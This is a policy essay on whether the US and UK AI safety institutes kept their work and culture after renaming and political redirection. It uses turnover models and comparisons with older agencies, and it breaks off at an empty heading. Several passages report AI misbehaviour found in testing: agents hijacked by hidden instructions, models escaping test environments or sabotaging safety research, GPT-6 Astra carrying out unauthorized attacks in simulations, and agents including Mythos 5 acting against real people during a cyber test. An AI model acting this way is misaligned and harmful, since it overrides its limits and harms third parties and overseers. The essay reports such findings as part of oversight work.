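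Both sides should also agree that staff rarely hold out for long without outside help. According to the Wikisum notes, the EPA gave way most clearly when the president and Congress agreed on the cuts, and it recovered when Congress turned against Gorsuch. McKinney's thesis *Who's the boss*, which American University put online in 2023, makes a similar point about the agency's regional offices. She suggests that resistance and responsiveness need not belong to rival theories, and that researchers should work out which circumstances produce each.

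The staff of the Food and Nutrition Service received outside help without asking for it. The plan to have a consultant rewrite the food stamp regulations died as soon as members of Congress heard about it. David Rush, the scientist who had led the study of mothers and children, held a press conference and published his original results, and congressional investigators confirmed that the Service had altered them. In 1981 the Agriculture Department proposed to let schools count ketchup as a vegetable. A leak from political appointees in the department's legal office, followed by opposition from interest groups, newspapers and a House subcommittee, defeated the proposal. Career officials had stayed out of it, and the administration left school lunches alone for the rest of its time in office. One career official told Golden that "ketchup as a vegetable saved the school lunch program".

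## Short contracts, fast hiring and the passing on of a culture

Many of the Civil Rights Division's lawyers stayed from Nixon's presidency into Reagan's, long enough to show newer lawyers how the division worked. An agency can't pass on its culture this way if its experienced staff leave before they have taught anyone, or if it hires so fast that recruits learn mostly from other recruits. Both AI institutes ran this risk. The British one advertised some jobs lasting as little as six months, and the American one was so new in early 2025 that the government could probably dismiss many of its staff with little process.

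This doesn't settle whether the institutes had a culture. Computer models suggest that a culture can survive heavy turnover if an organization chooses its recruits carefully, and some studies of new police officers suggest that their outlook depends more on what they brought to the job than on what they learned there. Short contracts may help a new government replace a culture more than they prevent one from forming.

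### A model of how cultures last

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, who study organizations, built a computer simulation of the process in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). They gave each simulated employee a score for how fully that person shared the culture that management wanted. The program then repeated a few steps:

1. Some employees leave, and those with low scores are more likely to go.
2. The organization hires replacements, plus extra people if it is growing. The recruits' scores depend on who applies and how choosy the organization is.
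3. Managers pull everyone's score upward, while coworkers pull it toward their own average. Newcomers change more easily than long-serving staff.

Harrison and Carroll tried settings meant to resemble different kinds of organization, including an entrepreneurial firm and a government bureaucracy. The culture generally settled at a steady level, and high turnover did not necessarily weaken it.

One reason is that the people who leave tend to be the ones who never fitted in. In an invented office of ten, five people score 0.9 and five score 0.3, so the average is 0.6. Four of the low scorers quit, and the office replaces them with four people who score 0.6, the old average. The new average is 0.72, so the culture is stronger even though the office lost 40 percent of its staff in a year.

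Careful hiring can have a similar effect even if people leave at random. Suppose that a share d of the staff leaves each year and that the replacements have an average score of h. Everyone who stays moves a fraction s of the way from their current score to 1, because managers and colleagues keep teaching them. If the average score this year is C, next year's is:

C′ = (1 − d) × [C + s(1 − C)] + d × h

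The average stops moving when C′ equals C, which happens at:

C* = [(1 − d)s + dh] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)]

This is much simpler than Harrison and Carroll's model, but it shows what hiring can do. With s set at 0.5, three invented agencies end up as follows:

| Staff leaving each year | Recruits' average score | Where the culture settles |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.94 |

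The agency in the last row replaces two-fifths of its staff every year, but its culture is as strong as that of the agency in the first row, which loses almost no one.

High turnover is harmless to an agency's culture only as long as the people choosing the recruits believe in it. Suppose a new government appoints managers who stop teaching the old culture and pick recruits who score only 0.2 on it. An agency that starts at 0.9 and loses 40 percent of its staff a year falls to 0.45 within two years, while one that loses 6 percent a year is still at 0.82.

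Harrison and Carroll later applied the model to company mergers. LaPlante (2006) explains in an article for Stanford's business school that the strongest effects by then came from selective hiring, socialization by managers, and what Harrison and Carroll called alienation. Colleagues or managers might ignore employees who don't fit in, or give them unpleasant work, until they quit. In a merger or a change of government, the new management decides who doesn't fit. Reagan's appointees at the Food and Nutrition Service had a similar effect when they shut out the officials who believed most in its programs. Carroll told LaPlante that the finding should be treated with caution because it rested on "specific assumptions in a theoretical model".

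One of those assumptions is about who influences whom. In Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (2002), every member of an organization influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how culturally similar the two people are. If recruits who arrive together and think alike form strong ties, they could teach one another, which would help a young institute with few veterans. In *Shape up or ship out*, Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) ran further experiments on a model of this kind to test how far the published conclusions hold when the assumptions change.

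### How soon recruits outnumber the founders

A culture takes many years to reach a steady level. The AI institutes faced new governments within about fifteen months, so it also matters how many of the original staff were likely to remain by then.

Suppose an agency starts with N people, loses a share d of its staff each year and grows by a share g. After t years, N(1 − d)^t founders are left in a staff of N(1 + g)^t. The founders' share is therefore ((1 − d)/(1 + g))^t. Here are two illustrative agencies that both start with 100 people:

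| After two years | 40% leave each year, 50% growth | 6% leave each year, no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 225 | 100 |
| Founders still there | 36 (16%) | 88 (88%) |
| Joined in the past year | 135 (60%) | 6 (6%) |

In the slow-changing agency, the founders' share of the staff would take about thirty years to fall to 16 percent. Growth explains part of the difference, since the founders of the fast-growing agency would have fallen to 44 percent of its staff even if nobody had left.

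Fast hiring also makes it harder to teach newcomers how things work. In its second year, the fast-growing agency has 90 people who have been there for at least a year to teach 135 newcomers, while the other agency has 94 to teach six. This may be why Downs exempted organizations with very rapid growth or turnover from his rule that age brings conservatism.

If the 36 founders hold the senior posts and sit on the hiring panels, they may shape the agency more than the 135 newcomers do, despite being a small share of the staff. The formula also assumes that people leave gradually, but fixed-term appointments, which end on a set date unless renewed, can make the change sudden. If all the founders have two-year contracts and the government renews none of them, they go from holding all the original posts to holding none in a single month, without a minister dismissing anyone.

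### Temporary posts in London

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a research engineer at £85,000 to £135,000 a year. The post was a temporary loan or secondment lasting 12 to 24 months. A loan is for a civil servant from another department, and a secondment is for someone from an outside employer.

The listing also described the post as "not fair and open". British civil service departments must normally appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees the rule, allows exceptions, including temporary appointments of up to two years. The institute did not explain its terms, but the label and the 24-month limit both match that exception, which would suit a new body that said it needed to move fast.

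The institute was still selective. Applicants could face two technical tests and four interviews. They also had to write about which technical projects the government most needed to undertake "to advance AI Safety", and the institute wanted people who already had "a sense of mission", a phrase Wilson also uses. Asking for a sense of mission does not prove that the institute had one, but in Harrison and Carroll's model, selective hiring of this kind keeps a culture strong.

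Expiring contracts probably did not help bring about the British renaming. Someone who took this job in autumn 2024 would still have been there when Kyle changed the institute's name in February 2025, and would have needed a new contract by autumn 2026 at the latest. The short terms mattered more afterward, because the government could reconsider each of these posts within two years of filling it. Pay also gave the government influence over staff, since at the bottom of the range half the salary was a special allowance for technical talent on top of ordinary civil service pay.

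It is less clear whether later posts became permanent. In *Research Scientist, AISI*, an undated job advert published after the renaming, the AI Security Institute promised recruitment by fair and open competition. That would have allowed permanent appointments, but departments can also fill fixed-term jobs by competition, and the advert gives no contract length. The institute still offered some short contracts, including a six-month one in its *Research Assistant* advert, which closed on 1 June 2026. That was a junior job for people such as recent master's graduates, so it isn't a good guide to senior researchers' terms.

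Some of the institute's scientific leaders have also left. In November 2026, AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. Jade Leung, by then vice-chair, was still there. Even if all the institute's first recruits had stayed, its growth to more than 100 technical staff would have reduced their share of the staff.

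### Probation in Washington

The American institute's staff were exposed for a different reason. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, when the government can dismiss them with few of the protections their colleagues have. A new agency has many employees on probation because it has just hired them. If the two invented agencies above both had a one-year probation, 60 percent of the fast-growing one's staff would be on it, compared with 6 percent at the other. A president who wanted to cut quickly could remove ten times as large a share of the younger agency's staff without singling it out.

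The Commerce Department had announced the institute only fifteen months before February 2025. Everyone it had hired from outside government on a two-year probation was still serving it, as was anyone on a one-year probation who had joined in the past twelve months. Nover, in *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI*, pointed out that being so new could make the institute especially vulnerable to such cuts.

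That month, Axios reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to lose 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the offices that carried out the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. Axios described the AI institute as "gutted".

In early March 2025 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 percent of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices, and no technical staff lost their jobs. The institute's researchers therefore seem to have been spared, though the remaining 31 may have included some of its other employees. The CHIPS offices were only a few years old, which probably helps explain why cuts to probationary staff fell there. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* reports one dismissed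 employee's claim that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone.

Nobody has fully explained why the number shrank. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order agencies to dismiss people, and the National Science Foundation had begun to take some of its staff back. But that ruling concerned other agencies, and NIST went ahead with its 73 dismissals. There is no sign that the institute's culture affected the outcome. Superiors and judges decided who kept or lost their jobs.

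The institute had more trouble keeping its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, announced her departure in early February 2025, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left at the start of the year. Fortune (2025) noted that neither body then had permanent leadership. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, became the institute's director in April 2026 and resigned after three months. MeriTalk counted this as the second change of leadership in that period.

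Leaders who come and go this quickly can't do much of the teaching done by the managers Harrison and Carroll describe. The founders Wilson describes, such as Hoover at the FBI, had many years to promote people who agreed with them. Kelly left before the institute's first recruits could gain much seniority. If the American staff shared an outlook by the renaming in June 2025, they are more likely to have brought it with them or learned it from one another than to have learned it from a long-serving chief.

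### What recruits already believed

Many of the institutes' researchers had worked on AI before they joined. The British institute said in 2024 that its staff included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and start-ups, along with professors of machine learning from Oxford and Cambridge. These people may already have agreed on how to test a model and which risks to take seriously. If so, an institute could have had a strong culture from the day it opened, much as hiring trained foresters helped the Forest Service develop its culture early.

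Whether those beliefs would last depends on how much a new job changes people. The political scientist Zachary Oberfield followed new police officers and welfare caseworkers through their first two years, contacting them five times. According to Jennings's (2016) review of his book *Becoming Bureaucrats*, they typically kept the motives they had started with, but how they saw themselves in the job came to depend on their dealings with the public. *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines* (2010), an earlier article from this research, found that many recruits changed their approach to following rules but stayed "tethered" to what they had expected when they joined. *Socialization and Self-Selection* (Oberfield 2012) found that the officers' views about using force came partly from what they learned and partly from who had chosen to become an officer.

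The longest of these studies covers one intake of police officers over ten years, and Oberfield found little evidence that the department had radically changed them. Because police training is unusually intense, he suggested that in government generally, selection and recruitment may matter more than anything that happens after people join. An AI institute that hires experienced researchers and puts them straight to work would presumably change them even less.

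In the same study, Oberfield found little evidence that officers who fitted the department badly were more likely to leave. In Harrison and Carroll's model, the departure of such people is one of the main reasons that turnover does no harm. One police department can't refute a general model, but careful hiring looks like a stronger reason to expect a culture to survive high turnover than the departure of misfits.

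Older research points the other way. *Police Socialization*, which also followed new officers in a large city department, found that socialization was "speedy and powerful". Recruits became less committed over time and ended up with an attitude of "lay low, don't make waves". The two sets of findings may be compatible, because people can keep their reasons for wanting a job while learning to be cautious in it. A department that teaches caution also helps a new government, because staff who have learned not to make waves are unlikely to fight a minister over their old priorities.

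Oberfield's evidence supports the imported-norms argument, but three things limit how far it applies to the AI institutes. His recruits joined old departments with settled ways, and he did not study what happens when a new government gives staff an order they dislike. The institutes also hired from several occupations, including civil servants, policy specialists and researchers from AI companies and universities, who may not have agreed with one another. A new government could exploit differences like those between the lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission.

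Research norms also mostly concern how to do the work, and much less which subject to study. A researcher who believes in careful experiments can run them on cyberattacks as easily as on bias, so an order to switch from bias to cyberattacks may disappoint her but wouldn't require her to do bad science. An order to hide or alter results would, and she might resign rather than stay and resist, as researchers at the Food and Nutrition Service did after appointees altered their study.

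A government can also change which norms new staff bring by changing what the institute looks for in applicants. The undated advert is some evidence that the British government had not done this by the time it appeared. The renamed institute still described its work as answering key questions in AI safety, and it counted experience in safety research as an advantage. This included work on interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model, and on control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy.

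## What changed at the US and UK institutes, and what did not

Job adverts give one clue to whether a government has changed an institute's work. Better evidence comes from which AI systems the staff test, what they publish and whom they answer to. By late 2026 there were three years of such evidence for both institutes, and it fits at least three readings:

- The institutes bent because they had no settled culture. Their staff had not worked together long enough to agree on what the job was, so new governments met little resistance.
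- Little was lost. Governments founded the institutes to test advanced AI systems, the staff went on testing them, and the rest was mostly a change of label.
- The change came from above, and no culture could have stopped it. Politicians and their appointees decided who led the institutes, what they could publish and where they belonged in government.

The claim about a missing culture is an inference from Wilson and Kaufman, who never wrote about AI institutes. The politicians, journalists and campaigners who have commented on the renamings mostly argue about priorities, independence and money. The claim is also hard to check, because it depends on what the staff believed before the pressure began. It is easier to find out whether testing continued and who gave the orders. Testing may have continued while officials decided to keep the results inside government.

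### What the American staff tested

Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming of the American institute as a break with the past, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never limited companies much, because they had shared their models with it voluntarily. It still looked likely to turn from making AI safer to helping American companies move faster, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

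The official priorities did change. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave its outside advisers a presentation that listed five focus areas for the institute:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy;
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition between the United States and China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

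Neither testing nor safety is on the list, but according to the same presentation, most of the staff's work was testing. The list alone therefore overstates how far the Trump administration had redirected the institute. Staff measured how well new models wrote software, reasoned and did mathematics. They checked whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and led a taskforce of defense, intelligence, energy and health agencies that shared expertise for those checks. They also produced quick evaluations of new Chinese models.

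Their research method for testing AI agents passed from one administration to the next, but it gained a new purpose. An agent that can read and act on someone's email and files may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. To study this, the staff built an imitation of a common office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first experiments in January 2025, the month Trump took office. Later they built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, using a process modeled on evolution, and measures how much effort it takes to break into each model. They used it to compare American models with Chinese ones, which served the new aim of tracking competition with China, and found the Chinese models much more vulnerable.

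In May 2026 the US institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what a model is capable of. The institute kept its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them with the companies to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

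| Task | Before the renaming | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models before release | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two on new terms, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Testing how attackers can hijack AI agents | First experiments | An automated system, with comparisons between countries |
| Comparing Chinese models with American ones | Not a founding task | A regular activity |
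| Promoting the adoption of American AI | Not a founding task | First on the list of focus areas |
| Reducing algorithmic discrimination | On Akin Gump's list of tasks | Not a focus area |

NIST's website lists the institute's other work in 2026, which included guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, an initiative on standards for agents, and an agreement to help the federal government's purchasing agency evaluate models before buying them. Much of this would have fitted the institute's original brief. The institute's tasks therefore support the view that little was lost, at least up to May 2026.

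The American institute's published reports changed more than its testing did. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the renaming, the American reports on particular models that drew the most attention were about Chinese ones. Two covered DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. Another covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

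### Directors, reports and reporting lines in Washington

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the institute, then dropped him almost at once. Axios wrote that officials had reportedly pushed him out after four days, while Mitchell's sources described a change of mind during his onboarding. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

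When President Taft dismissed Gifford Pinchot from the Forest Service, the agency Kaufman studied, he gave the rangers another forester as their chief. By contrast, the Commerce Department replaced a machine-learning researcher as director of the US institute with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on 30 June, was standing in.

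The order to stop publishing came between Fall's appointment and his resignation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd noted that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also let the head of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026).

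About a week later, news broke that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Wall Street Journal's story, which was based on unnamed sources. The officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help an attacker. But some officials thought the order also gave a new group work the institute was already doing. Reagan's appointees had used the same method, taking work from career staff and giving it to others.

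The pause applied to publication, and the institute was to keep evaluating models privately. But the pause was not complete. In July, NIST's website published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another new model from Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that the model trailed the leading American models. This result suited an administration that wanted to track competition with China, which may help explain why the study was published.

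The institute had supporters, and several of them spoke up:

- OpenAI called for a stronger institute shortly before news of the pause broke.
- Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish its research as far as possible.
- In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna criticized the lack of a permanent director and gaps in the testing of Chinese models, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

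The institute's supporters had achieved little by November, when the Associated Press story on ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. At the EPA in 1983, pressure from Congress helped force out the agency's head, and enforcement recovered. That took about two years, though, and the institute's supporters had had only five months.

Meanwhile, the White House was bringing the institute closer. In October, Reuters relayed a report of a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By early November, staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry,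 while others thought being nearer the president might bring it more prominence and money. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the cyber office for the time being. If the October plan went ahead, the three officials would then work partly for him.

Political superiors made all these decisions without needing the staff's agreement, which is strong evidence that the change came from above. A shared culture can affect how carefully people run a test, but it can't appoint a director or post a report on a government website. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's contradictory impulses about regulation, its cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests, all of which lie outside the institute.

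The evidence for a missing culture is much weaker. The ABC News story mentions departures from the institute but gives no reasons for them. If researchers left because they could no longer publish, that would suggest strong professional norms, even though the departures would have weakened the institute, whereas departures for better pay would be little evidence about culture.

### What the British government dropped and what it kept

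On 24 February 2025, ten days after renaming the British institute, Peter Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would continue to address bias through other programs, including one that supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Kyle also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. This instruction was only partly new, because DSIT had already put open-source systems within the institute's scope in 2023.

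The institute's leaders and ministers argued that nothing essential had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Sims reported in a security trade magazine that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. Both had reasons to make the change look small, so the institute's publications are better evidence of whether it was.

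The AI Security Institute lists about 25 blog posts from the year before the renaming and about 70 from the following twenty months. The table below gives examples from each period for the founding paper's four areas of testing, and for crime, which Kyle added in 2025:

| Area | Under the old name | Under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Help with doing harm | Cyber, chemical and biological tests of leading models (May 2024) | Cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026); studies of biological AI tools (October 2026) |
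| Effects on society | A study of whether people want AI to seem human (September 2024) | Studies of voters who use chatbots (September 2025) and of AI persuasion (December 2025) |
| Strength of safeguards | Principles for evaluating them (February 2025) | An automated way of breaking the strongest ones (February 2026) |
| Loss of control | Plans for arguments that a system is safe, with a focus on this risk (August 2024) | Tests of whether models can copy themselves, escape from test environments or sabotage safety research (2025–26) |
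| Crime | None | A method for testing whether models help with fraud and cybercrime (early 2026) |

Blog posts do not show how researchers divide their time, and an institute may choose not to write about some of its work. But the founding paper named bias as a subject for testing, and no post from before the renaming mentions it in its title or summary. Kyle may therefore have removed a task that the staff had hardly begun. Manipulation and damage to democracy were listed under the same heading as bias in 2023, and the institute kept working on both.

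The UK institute's research on loss of control grew. Fifteen days after Kyle's letter, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In the following months it released a benchmark for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself without help) and a software library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. Ministers supported this work in public. In October 2025, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), an answer to a question in the House of Lords, included risks from autonomous systems in the institute's research. In March 2026 a junior minister told Parliament that the institute was studying whether AI could evade human control and how readily models act in ways nobody intended. The institute was also funding outside research on the problem through a program with up to £27 million to spend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial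 Intelligence*). By then the program had chosen 60 projects.

The broad functions survived too. The AI Security Institute describes its work as testing leading systems before release, informing policymakers, and researching solutions, which closely matches what DSIT asked of it in 2023. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines results from tests that began in November 2023 and does not separate those from before and after the renaming.

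All this is good evidence that the UK institute lost little, but weak evidence that its culture protected the work. Kyle never asked the staff to stop studying loss of control, so their commitment to it was not tested. His letter ended with a warning that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Critics objected more to the institute's new partners. With the renaming, the institute began working more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, warned that superficial checks done in the name of security could get military AI systems approved before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of the industry. The institute now served new partners, so the British government did redirect it to some extent, even if the staff ran the same tests.

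The staff seem to have taken up their new work on crime without much trouble. The institute explained its plans in mid-2025 and had a testing method by early 2026, whereas Wilson's Social Security employees did their unwelcome disability work late and badly. Perhaps the institute had no settled culture to resist the change. An equally good explanation is that testing whether a model can help a fraudster takes much the same skills as testing whether it can help a hacker, so the researchers had little reason to dislike the new work.

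### A new prime minister moves the institute

Andy Burnham's reorganization of July 2026 also moved responsibility for the British institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Specifically, responsibility went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser.

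The institute did not become part of the Taskforce, which is meant to carry out the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Vallance answers directly to Burnham, while the Taskforce answers to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, and the AI minister, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*. In 2023 the government separated the search for uses of AI from the testing of its dangers, but both now belong to one office, in separate units. Wilson would expect the two missions to compete, and a prime minister who wants growth may prefer the Taskforce's. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the wider reorganization a mistake and asked Burnham to make responsibilities clearer.

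The institute also changed leaders. Adam Beaumont was its director at the end of 2025, and by November 2026 it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had played a leading part in setting it up, gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September after more than two years, for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office. By November the chief scientist and research director of its early years had also left. If the institute's direction had depended on its early leaders, it should have begun to change in 2026.

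The UK institute published at least as much as before. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. It also reported an embarrassing incident in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber tests. In October it described the security changes it had made as a result and published an inquiry into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had done this. Burnham's government could have stopped these posts if it had wanted a quiet institute, but it did not.

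On 29 November the directors warned Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read that passage aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne, who was questioning him, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the full letter on the government website (AI Security Institute, 2026).

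Burnham used the occasion to call on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was asking for more attention to a danger the institute had studied since its first year. An institute with no culture would probably have responded the same way as one with a strong culture, because the new principal wanted what the staff were already doing.

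The British institute depends on companies to let it test their models, however strong its staff's sense of mission. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute was sometimes slow to answer legislators too. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a House of Commons committee complained the same month that it had waited almost two months for a reply to a request for a meeting.

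### Same age, different outcomes

The two institutes began in the same week. Both were renamed in 2025, when many staff at each were new, on short contracts or on probation. In 2026 both lost leaders and moved closer to the head of government. But by autumn the British institute was publishing findings about the most advanced American models, while the American institute was under orders to keep most of its findings private. Americans who wanted a government assessment of GPT-6 Astra probably had to rely on the British institute.

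Age can't explain this difference, since the institutes are the same age. It doesn't explain the order of events in Washington very well either. Lutnick renamed the institute when it was 19 months old and left most of its testing in place. The more damaging changes came a year later, when the staff had been there longer. If youth had been the main weakness, the institute should have been easier to redirect in 2025 than in 2026. The White House's concerns fit the timing better, because the order to stop publishing came as officials grew alarmed about what the newest models could do. But staff departures may have weakened the institute in the meantime, so the argument isn't conclusive.

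Culture could explain the contrast if it was stronger at the British institute, which was larger, paid well, and put applicants through several tests and interviews. Leung stayed well beyond the renaming, whereas the American institute's first director left before its name changed. Wilson also expected British officials to be harder for politicians to challenge than American ones, so he would have predicted this outcome.

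The two cases are hard to compare because the governments asked for different things. Kyle wanted the British staff to drop a subject they had barely touched and add one that suited their skills, while White House officials told the American staff to stop publishing. To learn whether culture made the difference, we would need to see how the British institute responded to the American order. If Burnham had told it in June 2026 to keep its reports private, its staff would probably have obeyed, since they work for the government and publish on its websites. Some might have resigned or spoken to the press, as some of Reagan's career officials did, and a strong culture would have made that more likely.

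The two institutes also differ in their budgets and in the rivalries around them. The US institute has a much smaller budget, so other agencies could bypass it more easily. Disagreement among principals can protect an agency, as when Congress protected the EPA from Reagan. In Washington, however, the principals were competing over who would test the most powerful models, and the institute lost ground to more influential agencies. Its superiors determined both its budget and its place in that contest, which again favors the view that the important changes came from above.

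Testing methods, which staff control most directly, changed least in both countries. This is consistent with the idea that researchers brought firm professional norms with them, but both governments also continued to want the tests, which could explain the same pattern. An order to soften a result or declare a dangerous model safe would strain those norms. Critics of the White House arrangement fear this kind of interference, but there is no public evidence so far that either institute has received such an order.

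## How older bodies fared under the same governments

The two AI institutes are the same age, so comparing them can't show whether a longer history would have helped either one. Other bodies under the same governments are a better test. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has cut or redirected American agencies founded between the 1860s and 2018. In Britain, Peter Kyle, who renamed the AI Safety Institute, also told a ten-year-old research institute to change its work. On the whole, older agencies did not keep more of their staff or their old tasks than younger ones. How an agency fared seems to have depended much more on whether the president wanted its work done.

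### Five American agencies

The federal civilian workforce shrank by 12 percent between September 2024 and January 2026, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. Against that average, here is what happened to five agencies:

| Agency | Founded | Culture before 2025 | Staff lost | Main work since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1901 | Scientists with strong professional norms | 15% | Continues |
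| Forest Service | 1905 | Kaufman's model of cohesion, more mixed since the 1990s | More than 25% | Continues with fewer people |
| Civil Rights Division, Justice Department | 1957 | Strong, with a habit of open argument | About 70% of its lawyers | Follows the president's priorities |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 1961 | Known for commitment to development work | 94.6% | Mostly ended |
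| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2018 | Technical specialists, with little time to settle | About a third | Continues, without most of its election work |

The NIST figure covers 2025 and comes from APS News' *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026). The Forest Service and USAID figures come from the Partnership, and the last two are press estimates. Only the entries for the Forest Service and the Civil Rights Division draw on evidence about culture that scholars (Kaufman and Golden, respectively) collected long before 2025. The other three entries describe reputations.

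USAID is the strongest counterexample to the idea that age or law protects an agency. It was 63 years old and rested on an act of Congress. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, did not ask Congress to repeal the act. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* recounts that the team fired the staff, cut off their computer access and took the sign down from the building. The State Department took over the remaining work.

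The Civil Rights Division is a better test of culture, because its lawyers had been arguing with political appointees since 1969. In spring 2025 its new head, Harmeet Dhillon, rewrote its sections' missions around the president's orders on subjects such as transgender athletes and voter fraud. In May, NPR reported that about 70 percent of the lawyers had left or were about to. Golden estimates that at least 25 left in protest during Reagan's eight years. The lawyers in 2025 could also take paid leave if they resigned, so not every departure was a protest. But people with strong views about civil rights law had the most reason to go, and their convictions may have helped Dhillon by emptying the posts sooner.

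CISA, the youngest of the five, lost a larger share of its staff than NIST but a far smaller share than USAID. Trump had signed the law that created CISA, but he distrusted the agency and in 2020 fired its first director for vouching for the election he had just lost. CISA shrank even though its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was the only large federal agency whose workforce grew, by 0.4 percent, over the sixteen months the Partnership tracked.

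A few hand-picked cases cannot settle whether an agency's age matters. NIST, USAID and CISA alone would suggest that older agencies are safer. But the Internal Revenue Service, which dates from 1862, lost almost a quarter of its staff, while the Transportation Security Administration, founded in 2001, lost 2.8 percent, which would suggest that younger agencies are safer. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of redirection, since an agency can keep everyone and still do different work.

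### What predicted the cuts

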